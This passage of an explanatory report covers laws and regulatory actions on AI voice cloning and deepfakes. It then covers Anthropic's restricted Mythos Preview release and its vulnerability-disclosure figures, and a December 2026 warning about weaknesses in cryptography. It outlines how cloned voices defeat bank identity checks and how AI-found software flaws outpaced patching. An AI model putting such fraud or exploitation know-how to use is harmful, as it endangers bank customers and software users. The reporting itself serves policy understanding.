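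OpenAI also loosened its rules as it gained confidence. It had restricted uploads of photographs of people since Sora's first public release. By 23 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they confirmed that everyone shown had agreed. The new system relied on users' honesty, backed by stricter filters and a permanent watermark. OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March, which left little opportunity to see how well the system worked.

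Neither a new filter nor the closure could remove videos people had already downloaded. A week of unrestricted character videos, or of Martin Luther King clips, could keep circulating on platforms that often failed to label the videos' origin.

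## What did lawmakers and regulators do about cloned voices and faces?

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, one of its four requests was for policies to protect people's voices. Much of that work had already started. American regulators had ruled on AI voices in telephone calls, Tennessee had passed a law against imitating singers, and the European Union was close to finishing its AI Act. Lawmakers and regulators who gave reasons mostly cited scams, tools anyone could buy, or one notorious telephone call.

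| Measure | Who must do what | First public step | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of generators mark their output, and organisations disclose deepfakes | April 2021 | 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems due on 2 December |
| US rule on impersonation | Nobody may pose as a business or government agency | December 2021 | 1 April 2024 |
| China's "deep synthesis" rules | Providers label fakes and tell users to get consent before editing a face or voice | January 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
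| NO FAKES bill (US) | People and companies need consent to publish a digital replica of someone | October 2023 | Reintroduced as a bill in April 2025 |
| US ruling on AI voices in calls | Callers need consent before using one | November 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | People and companies need consent to exploit an imitation of someone's voice | January 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Nobody may publish intimate fakes without consent, and platforms remove them within 48 hours | June 2024 | 19 May 2025 for publishers, 19 May 2026 for platforms |

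OpenAI demonstrated Sora on 15 February 2024, six weeks before it announced Voice Engine. Work on every measure in the table except the TAKE IT DOWN Act had begun before either announcement, so the announcements can't have prompted that work.

OpenAI might still have had some influence in private, since it said it had been showing its voice technology to policymakers from the summer of 2023. Two American agencies took up AI voices that November. But one of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had already held a workshop on voice cloning in January 2020. Its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) explained the agency's later work by noting that scammers were already cloning voices and that publicly available tools were spreading.

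### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The recording told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", one of Biden's favourite words.

The call was cheap and quick to make. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, Kramer e-mailed the script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two finished recordings by 10:13. The acquaintance, a street magician, received $150. He used ElevenLabs, which a journalist had used a year earlier to break into his own bank account. A calling company then made 9,581 calls. Voters saw the number of a former state party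 chair who was actually campaigning for people to write in Biden's name.

Kramer testified that he had wanted to send a wake-up call about AI and the lack of rules for it, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but the FCC concluded that he had meant to defraud voters and keep them from voting. New Hampshire's legislature reacted quickly. On 28 March, the day before the Voice Engine preview, it passed a law requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI, according to GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you*.

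The authorities pursued Kramer under existing laws. In September 2024, the FCC fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 for displaying someone else's number. He would have broken that law even if he had used a human impressionist. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) pointed out that the agency accused neither Kramer nor Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, of breaking the main law on robocalls. Lingo settled for $1 million.

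In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal counts, which included voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved its date.

A civil case went better for the three voters who sued, partly because it required a lower standard of proof and Kramer never appeared. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended awarding each voter $500 under federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state election laws, then tripling the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted deliberately. In November the district judge ordered Kramer to pay and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide. Kramer said he would not pay the voters or the FCC.

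Two other companies involved in the calls had accepted a consent judgment in May, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*. Established firms are easier to hold to account than a consultant who ignores the court, but even Kramer was easy to pursue because he admitted what he had done. A caller who worked from abroad and kept quiet would be much harder to reach under any of these laws.

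### An old law for new voices

The FCC released its ruling on AI voices 18 days after the robocall. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already barred using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to call homes without the recipient's consent, except in emergencies and a few other cases. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirmed that a cloned voice is artificial, even if it copies a real person or holds a conversation.

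The ruling took effect immediately. Anyone using an AI voice must get consent before calling and say who is responsible for the call. Advertisers must also give people a way to stop further calls. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, said state attorneys general could now pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

The FCC cited press coverage of the fake Biden robocall, but the call probably only hastened the ruling. The agency had opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023 and said then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law. On 16 January, five days before the robocall, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this. Nobody who commented on the inquiry objected.

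The ruling is most useful against mass callers and the companies that help them. A criminal who clones a child's voice to demand a ransom is already committing a serious crime and won't be deterred by a consent rule. The ruling also applies only to calls made to consumers, so it doesn't cover someone who calls a bank and plays a customer's cloned voice.

In August 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed going further by requiring callers to disclose that a call was AI-generated. It was still developing such rules when Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. By late 2025, Insurance Journal reported, it was showing signs of loosening regulation instead.

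### Should the toolmaker be liable?

The FTC announced a public contest, the Voice Cloning Challenge, on the same day the FCC opened its inquiry. Entrants had ten days in January 2024 to submit ideas for preventing unauthorised cloning, detecting it during a call or identifying it afterwards. Judges based half of each score on whether the idea would work and was practical, 30% on whether it would keep up as cloning improved, and 20% on whether it put the burden on companies rather than consumers.

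The FTC named four winners on 8 April, ten days after the Voice Engine preview. OmniSpeech and the voice authentication supplier Pindrop proposed detectors. Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis proposed DeFake, which adds small distortions to a recording so that cloning software can't copy the voice properly. OriginStory would use sensors already built into many devices to pick up signals from a speaker's throat and mouth, then mark the recording as human.

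DeFake protects only recordings treated before they are posted, so it can't help people whose voices are already online. Zhang called his work a first step. OriginStory avoids the race between cloning and detection by verifying real speech at its source, but it helps a listener only if both the speaker's and the listener's devices support it. Three of the winners shared $35,000, and Pindrop was too large to qualify for money. The contest was a sensible way to find ideas, but the prize would hardly cover the cost of building one into millions of phones.

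The FTC began work on its rule against impersonation in December 2021, long before voice cloning was a common concern. The rule took effect on 1 April 2024, three days after the Voice Engine preview. It forbids people to pose as a government agency, a business or one of their officers, so it covers a fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice but not one who clones a grandchild's. The FTC considers both kinds of deception illegal under its general powers, but a specific rule makes it easier to seek penalties and refunds.

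In February 2024, the FTC proposed covering the impersonation of private individuals as well, and its chair, Lina Khan, named voice cloning as a reason. The agency also proposed making companies liable if they supplied a tool that they knew, or had reason to know, scammers were using for impersonation. This could have mattered a great deal to companies selling voice cloning. OpenAI's caution put it at a disadvantage to competitors that sold similar products, and liability would have given them a reason to be careful too.

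Technology groups objected to the liability proposal, according to the Federal Register (2024), the American government's official journal. The Consumer Technology Association and TechNet worried that companies would have to police misuse at their own expense, and that developers would abandon legitimate products because a fraudster might use them. The Abundance Institute complained that the evidence contained no incident that met the existing legal test for supplying the means of deception. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in generative AI, also opposed the proposal but supported protecting individuals.

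In December 2024, the FTC dropped supplier liability from its proposal "at this time". According to Crowell & Moring's *How FTC Consumer Protection May Fare Under Reg Freeze*, it held a hearing on the rest of the proposal on 17 January 2025, three days before the new administration took office. The FTC's 2026 agenda still listed the impersonation rule as a current project, without specifying which change was under consideration.

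### A right to one's own voice

Tennessee went further than the FTC by making some toolmakers liable. Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act on 21 March 2024, eight days before the Voice Engine preview. The state had long given people a property right in their name and likeness, and the act extended it to their voice, including simulations. A person may sue someone who publishes an imitation without permission, and a record company may sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. The act gives some protection to news reporting, commentary and satire.

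People can also sue a company that distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to reproduce someone's voice or likeness without permission. A website that offers imitations of famous singers is an obvious target. A general service such as ElevenLabs could argue that unauthorized cloning is not its primary purpose, because most of its customers clone their own voices or have consent. A fraudster's misuse of the service would therefore not necessarily make the company liable.

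Lee had proposed the law in January, with the support of Nashville's music industry. Musicians were already worried about songs like "Heart on My Sleeve", which an anonymous producer released in April 2023 with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of plays before streaming services removed it.

The same song helped prompt the NO FAKES bill, which would give everyone in the United States a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A group of senators published a draft in October 2023, introduced the bill in July 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, people could sue those who make or publish unauthorised replicas, as well as companies whose products are designed mainly to make them. Online services would have to remove replicas after a complaint.

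OpenAI supported the bill, which is perhaps the clearest case of the company acting on its own advice about protecting voices. But senators had drafted it five months before the Voice Engine preview, and OpenAI could have supported it just as well after releasing the model.

### Intimate fakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only measure in the table that began after both of OpenAI's announcements, but it was prompted by AI apps that remove the clothes from people in photographs, not by those announcements. In October 2023 a classmate used one of these apps on pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared the results on Snapchat. Berry and her mother spent months trying to get the images removed, and appeared with Senator Ted Cruz when he introduced the bill in June 2024.

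President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The law immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must now take down an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

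The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platforms' duties on 19 May 2026. It had already written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, and it opened a website for complaints. According to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*, a platform risks a penalty of $53,088 for each violation. This gives people who aren't famous and don't have an agent stronger protection than a report button, at least if the fake is sexual.

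Victims still have to find an image before they can ask a platform to remove it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists what a request must contain: a signature, enough information to locate the image, a statement of good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. Orrick also notes that some of the platforms' obligations remain uncertain. Copies are one likely source of dispute, since the act requires platforms to remove identical ones, and cropping or recolouring a picture creates a different file. The act doesn't cover cloned speech, or a fake video that humiliates someone without being intimate.

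South Korea also acted after an outbreak of abuse. In August 2024 journalists and activists exposed networks of Telegram chat rooms where members swapped sexual deepfakes, many of them showing schoolgirls and students. Within about a month, the National Assembly voted to make possessing or watching such material punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making it from five years to seven. The American act, by contrast, punishes publication, so someone who makes an intimate fake of an adult and keeps it private does not break that law.

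### Labels required by law

The European Commission proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, almost three years before the Sora demonstration. The duty is now in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Confusion about that date was understandable, because the EU had just postponed other parts of the act. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that the rules for most high-risk AI systems moved to December 2027, while the transparency rules largely kept their original dates. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the transparency rules began to apply.

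Article 50 requires a company that offers a generator to mark its output in a form that software can read. An organisation that uses a generator to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it is one, although a lighter form of disclosure is enough for obviously artistic or satirical work. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking to generators already on the market before 2 August, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, while new generators had to comply immediately. *AI Act Update*, from Luxembourg's business federation FEDIL, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

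Article 50's duty to disclose doesn't apply to private people acting outside their work, so someone who makes a fake of a neighbour for amusement doesn't have to label it under that article. To address one kind of private abuse, the EU used the same amending regulation to ban AI systems designed to generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period that also ended on 2 December 2026.

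China acted earlier and required more of platforms. Its deep synthesis rules took effect more than a year before the Sora demonstration. Since 1 September 2025, further measures have required generators to add both a visible and a hidden label, and platforms to check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. Article 50 of the EU AI Act places no such duty on platforms, so even a fully compliant generator's mark can disappear on upload, as Sora's labels did.

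Article 50 of the EU AI Act came too late for the first wave of realistic fakes. OpenAI had already released Sora 2 and closed it to the public before the article began to apply.

### What a label does not do for a bank

Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argued that the EU's rules have a "gaping hole" where identity verification should be. Article 50 is meant to inform an audience, but a fraudster on the telephone has no intention of disclosing that a voice is cloned.

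A criminal could clone a customer's voice with a generator that complies with the law, then play the clone to the bank through a loudspeaker. A label stored in the audio file is lost when the sound is played aloud. A watermark hidden in the sound itself might survive, but telephone lines discard part of the signal, and the bank would need a detector for every company's watermark. The criminal could also use an open-weight model and switch its watermark off.

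The bank could therefore infer almost nothing from a missing mark about whether the caller was genuine. A rule aimed at this problem would apply to the bank and specify what counts as proof of identity, as the American standards agency does for government systems. None of the measures in the table does this.

### Can people learn to hear the difference?

OpenAI also asked for the public to be taught what AI can fake. The FTC had started on this too, publishing an alert in March 2023 about scammers who clone a relative's voice to fake an emergency. A direct test of such warnings would give one to a random half of a group, then compare how many people in each half fell for a cloned call some weeks later. The available experiments are less direct, and they give little reason to expect that people who have been warned will recognise a cloned voice by ear.

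Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played real and synthetic speech to 529 people in English or Mandarin. Listeners spotted the fakes 73% of the time, with no difference between the languages. Hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand improved detection only slightly. The listeners knew that some clips were fake and had nothing else to think about, so their task was much easier than judging a call from a relative who seems to be in trouble. The researchers also used older software than scammers have now. They published their results seven months before OpenAI recommended public education.

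Later voice clones were harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), people who compared a clone with a recording of the real speaker thought they were hearing the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate test, people asked whether a voice was AI-generated correctly identified the artificial ones only about 60% of the time.

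*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) found that listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human, against 62% of real recordings, which means they took 38% of the real voices to be artificial. A warning that only makes people more suspicious could therefore help them catch more fakes but also lead them to hang up on more real calls from relatives.

The three voters who sued Kramer all realised that the call was not from Biden, and all three voted. They are not a random sample of the people he called, and the content of the message also gave them reason to doubt it, because a president was asking his own supporters to stay at home.

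Like Schwab, the FTC advised people in its 2023 alert to call back on a known number. This doesn't require them to get better at detecting cloned voices by ear, but a frightened parent still has to remember to do it.

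## Did holding back AI hacking abilities get systems repaired in time?

A release delay should work better for hacking than for voice cloning, provided that defenders get the model before attackers do. Programmers can fix a software flaw and send the fix to everyone who uses the software, whereas nobody can install an update that makes cloned voices easier to recognise. In 2026, Anthropic tried giving defenders access first with Claude Mythos Preview.

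Companies used the time to repair a great deal of their own software. But much of the internet also depends on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Its maintainers received reports of far more flaws than they could deal with, and had probably repaired no more than a tenth of those flaws when Anthropic released a similar model to the public.

### Sixty-three days

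Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Cloudflare and Cisco. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, gave the reasons: no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and other companies would soon have models as capable. Until then, the partners could find and repair flaws before attackers with such models found them.

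Anthropic was widening the programme by 5 June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. If the new organisations joined around 5 June, they had their model for only a few days before that release.

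Sixty-three days is less time than the software industry usually allows for repairing a single flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details after about 90 days. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April and took all 90 days would have finished on 6 July, almost four weeks after the release of Fable 5. One who received a report on 22 May and took as long would have finished on 20 August.

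Part of the restriction continued, however, because Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept similar limits on later models but relaxed them for vetted security workers. In October it offered three levels of access, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped an ordinary user at the first request in every task and stopped a user with basic defensive access in 46 tasks. A user approved for simulated attacks was never blocked and completed 34 tasks.

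As with Voice Engine, the public could use the model before it could use the full capability. The 63 days are therefore a minimum. The safeguards extended that time for as long as they held and nobody offered an equivalent model without them. Open-weight models, whose users can remove such safeguards, were some months behind.

### From a suspected flaw to a repaired computer

Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May its model had listed 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of these as high or critical, the two most serious grades. Both figures are the model's own assessments, before anyone checked them.

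Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. The firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 of them high or critical. This is a good record for a program, but a specialist still had to examine every finding to weed out the false ones.

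Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports across 281 projects by 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a mailing list for open-source security. It sent 1,129 of these without waiting for the check, because some maintainers had asked it to. Coopersmith noted that Anthropic called a flaw "disclosed" when it had told the maintainers, not the public.

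Maintainers then had to write, test and release a repair, known as a patch. They had patched 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of those. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity.

A patch protects a device only once it is installed. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption program built into billions of devices, and could have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. After wolfSSL's maintainers fixed the code, manufacturers still had to put the new version into their products and get it onto devices already in use. The industry usually withholds the details of a flaw for about 45 days after the patch comes out to allow time for this work. Anthropic's figures don't track flaws beyond the release of a patch, so they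 don't show how many devices were repaired.

### Why were there so few patches?

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within their 90-day window. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic might have missed their patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly because other people had been sending them worthless bug reports written by AI. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

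The first explanation can be tested against the totals Anthropic (2026) gave on its dashboard for 2 November, because by then even the most recent of the May reports was more than 90 days old.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
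| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch. So lack of time can't explain most of the shortfall, although some of those reports may since have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes.

Unannounced patches are harder to assess. Anthropic had Claude search the projects' code for them, and 629 is the number Anthropic knew of. Maintainers had replied to only 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, and it seems unlikely that most of those who hadn't replied had quietly fixed the problem.

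Overload fits the figures better. Over the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day, while the number of patches rose by about three a day. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. At the same pace from 22 May, the number of patches would have reached roughly 155 by the release of Fable 5.

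Anthropic also said in May that high-severity and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched, so it is weak evidence about the reports nobody had started on.

The checking stage was slow as well. By November the security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had confirmed many more flaws than it could report. It had sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without the firms' check, which left the maintainers to do some of the checking themselves.

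Money could relieve some of this pressure. Anthropic formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps open-source maintainers process bug reports. But volunteers can't hire and train colleagues in nine weeks, and newcomers need to understand a program before they can repair it safely. Maintainers would have had more time if Anthropic had held back longer, and help that began before April might have enabled them to use the time.

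### Two counts of the repairs

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, published a much lower number. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger on 8 September and found only 202 flaws marked as fixed. He compared this with 26,153 suspected flaws and concluded that maintainers had repaired 0.8%. Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patches at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts.

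The gap was wider in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Poireault (2026) reported the lower number in a trade press article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

The ledger almost certainly omits some repairs. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a flaw, which lets outsiders verify later that Anthropic hasn't changed those details. Anthropic reveals the project's name only when the disclosure period ends, and it has updated the ledger in occasional large batches. VulnCheck searched public records and found 442 flaws with CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers, that it could attribute to Anthropic. A CVE number doesn't prove that anyone has released a patch, but 442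 is about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

Dividing fixes by suspected flaws also makes the maintainers look worse than they were, since they can't repair flaws nobody has told them about. In the September ledger, maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws they knew about (those listed as fixed or as reported but not yet fixed). That is still low, so the choice of count matters less to the conclusion than readers might expect from the argument over it.

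Garrity's doubts about quality are more important. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had graded, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

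Anthropic's own success rate had meanwhile risen to 94.2%. That rate comes from the security firms and includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that maintainers will decide not to fix, for example because no attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November, so the number of reported flaws was lower than in October (*About this dashboard*, 2026). A report without a patch may therefore describe a minor bug or no flaw at all, which makes the backlog less dangerous than it looks. The backlog still takes just as much work, because maintainers have to read a report before rejecting it.

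Delays in reporting also wasted some of the effort. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expected this to happen more often as findings waited in the queue and other people discovered the same flaws.

By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws, and it argued that the danger had been exaggerated. The low count is encouraging, but a successful restriction would also produce a low count, since the purpose was to repair flaws before anyone attacked them. The count covers only attacks that someone noticed, on flaws that already had a public number, so it can't show how many of the unpublished flaws an attacker could use.

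### Companies that own their code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. It found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Its programmers knew the code, could decide for themselves what to repair first, and could send the fixes straight to users in the next update.

This is probably the best example from any release delay of an outsider using the time well. Mozilla used the model Anthropic was withholding to find 271 flaws, and finished the work by 22 May, before the public release. There is no evidence that this reduced harm, because nobody knows which of the flaws attackers would have found.

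Other partners also reported finding or fixing many bugs. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to Anthropic.

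By October, Anthropic said that partners had found and verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, The Hacker News reported. The figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thought the true number was at least five times higher. It doesn't show how many of the flaws were repaired. The open-source figures show that repairs can fall far behind discoveries, although companies with paid staff have probably repaired a larger share of their flaws.

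Companies without Mythos Preview made repairs too. In May, Anthropic said that customers of its Claude Security service had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, which meant they didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. Project Glasswing may have encouraged some of this work, as Anthropic believed, but companies using a public model didn't need Anthropic to withhold a better one, so much of the credit should go to the warning rather than the decision to withhold the model.

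With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6, though the two searches may also have differed in effort. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already on sale could also find large numbers of flaws, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. Mythos Preview also did best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of exploiting flaws that were developed with Anthropic's support. If the model's main advantage was in exploiting flaws, the restriction probably hindered attackers more than it helped defenders, because an attacker has to turn a flaw into a working break-in, while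 a defender can often repair it after only confirming that it is real.

### Banks, officials and everyone else

Officials treated the model as a risk to banks from the first day, and the US Treasury held a meeting about it on 7 April. At least one bank became a Glasswing partner, but the result Anthropic reported from it in May was a stopped fraud, not a software repair. A criminal had taken over a customer's e-mail account and made spoof phone calls, a deception similar to the later stages of the Fideuram fraud. This time the bank, with the model's help, detected the fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million and stopped it before the money left.

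According to ExecutiveGov, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned in June that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. They urged organisations to improve their security, which they could do without access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic likewise told companies to install patches faster, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed records of activity on their networks. Anthropic acknowledged that this was standard advice, but it helps even when a patch doesn't arrive in time.

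Even after the expansion, only about 200 organisations had the model. Anthropic had begun with those whose software many others use. This was a sensible way to spread the benefit, since a repair by one large supplier protects all its customers, but only once they install it. A hospital or small bank outside the programme also couldn't use the model to examine programs it had written itself, or equipment whose manufacturer had gone out of business.

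Project Glasswing was partly meant to help open-source maintainers, but many experienced it mainly as a stream of reports from a model they didn't have access to. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source programs generally, and to closed-source ones only where Anthropic has permission to search. A company with closed-source software could therefore wait until it was ready before allowing a search, but a volunteer maintainer might not learn of one until the first report arrived.

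### A warning without details

In December 2026, the American government and several AI companies asked the world to replace part of its encryption without revealing what was wrong with it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies were withholding the details of these weaknesses as well as the models that found them.

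The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so maintainers can't repair them by correcting a few lines of code. Public-key cryptography, which lets computers exchange secrets and check signatures, relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to take too long to solve. Organisations were already preparing to replace the common methods because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break them. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics. Organisations therefore have a remedy, but they have to find and replace every use of the old methods.

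On 2 December, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the request the same day, according to Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

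| Who | What officials asked, or the companies promised | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems | List the public-key methods they use, remove unapproved ones, and plan for equipment that can't be updated | Immediately |
| Buyers of new national security systems | Choose quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
| Other American organisations | Speed up the change, starting with critical and high-risk systems | No date |
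| British organisations with sensitive data or complex systems | Adopt recommended settings for web connections and learn their cloud provider's plans | No date |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Change their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |

The January date came from an existing policy, as Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. President Trump had also signed an order in June to speed up the transition. Otto gives the order's deadline as 2030 for the whole federal government, while Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Either way, officials had set these dates before they announced the discoveries.

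The December warning changed some plans. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had brought their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, also told organisations to speed up and planned a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. But the clearest new commitment came from the companies that had found the problem, which knew far more about it than anyone they were warning.

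Outsiders didn't know which cryptographic methods had the weaknesses. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) described how people tried to work it out from fragments. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received a briefing, and advised everyone to assume the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography were affected. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, passed on a source's claim that one widely used standard was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. As Soghoian understood it, the experts who knew the facts had promised to keep them secret.

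Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing research two days before the government's warning that found theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum methods. Otto's report connected the warning to that research, and Matishak and Martin couldn't tell whether the two were related. The joint statement of 5 December said they were unrelated and that the unpublished findings didn't affect the post-quantum standards. Without that clarification, an organisation could have decided to wait for better replacements, the opposite of what officials wanted. A day later, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards.

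A good reason for secrecy is that naming the weak method would tell attackers where to look, and changing the world's encryption takes years, while a maintainer can patch a program within weeks. Organisations can start without the name because the remedy is the same for all the old methods, but they need it to decide what to replace first and whether the danger justifies the cost. Soghoian feared that a rushed transition would cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. For equipment that can't change yet, NSA's guidance offered larger versions of some established methods as a stopgap.

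Secrecy also makes it difficult to say how much time anyone has. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act", but they didn't publish the dates on which they found them. They noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, so others may find the same weaknesses before the work is done. Soghoian also raised the possibility that NSA had known about the weaknesses for years and kept quiet to use them. He had no evidence of this, but if it was true, earlier disclosure could have let organisations make the change at an ordinary pace.

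The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they are able to. An organisation that replaces its encryption in 2027 protects the messages it sends from then on, but not those that somebody copied in 2026.

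## How long does a window last when others can build the same thing?

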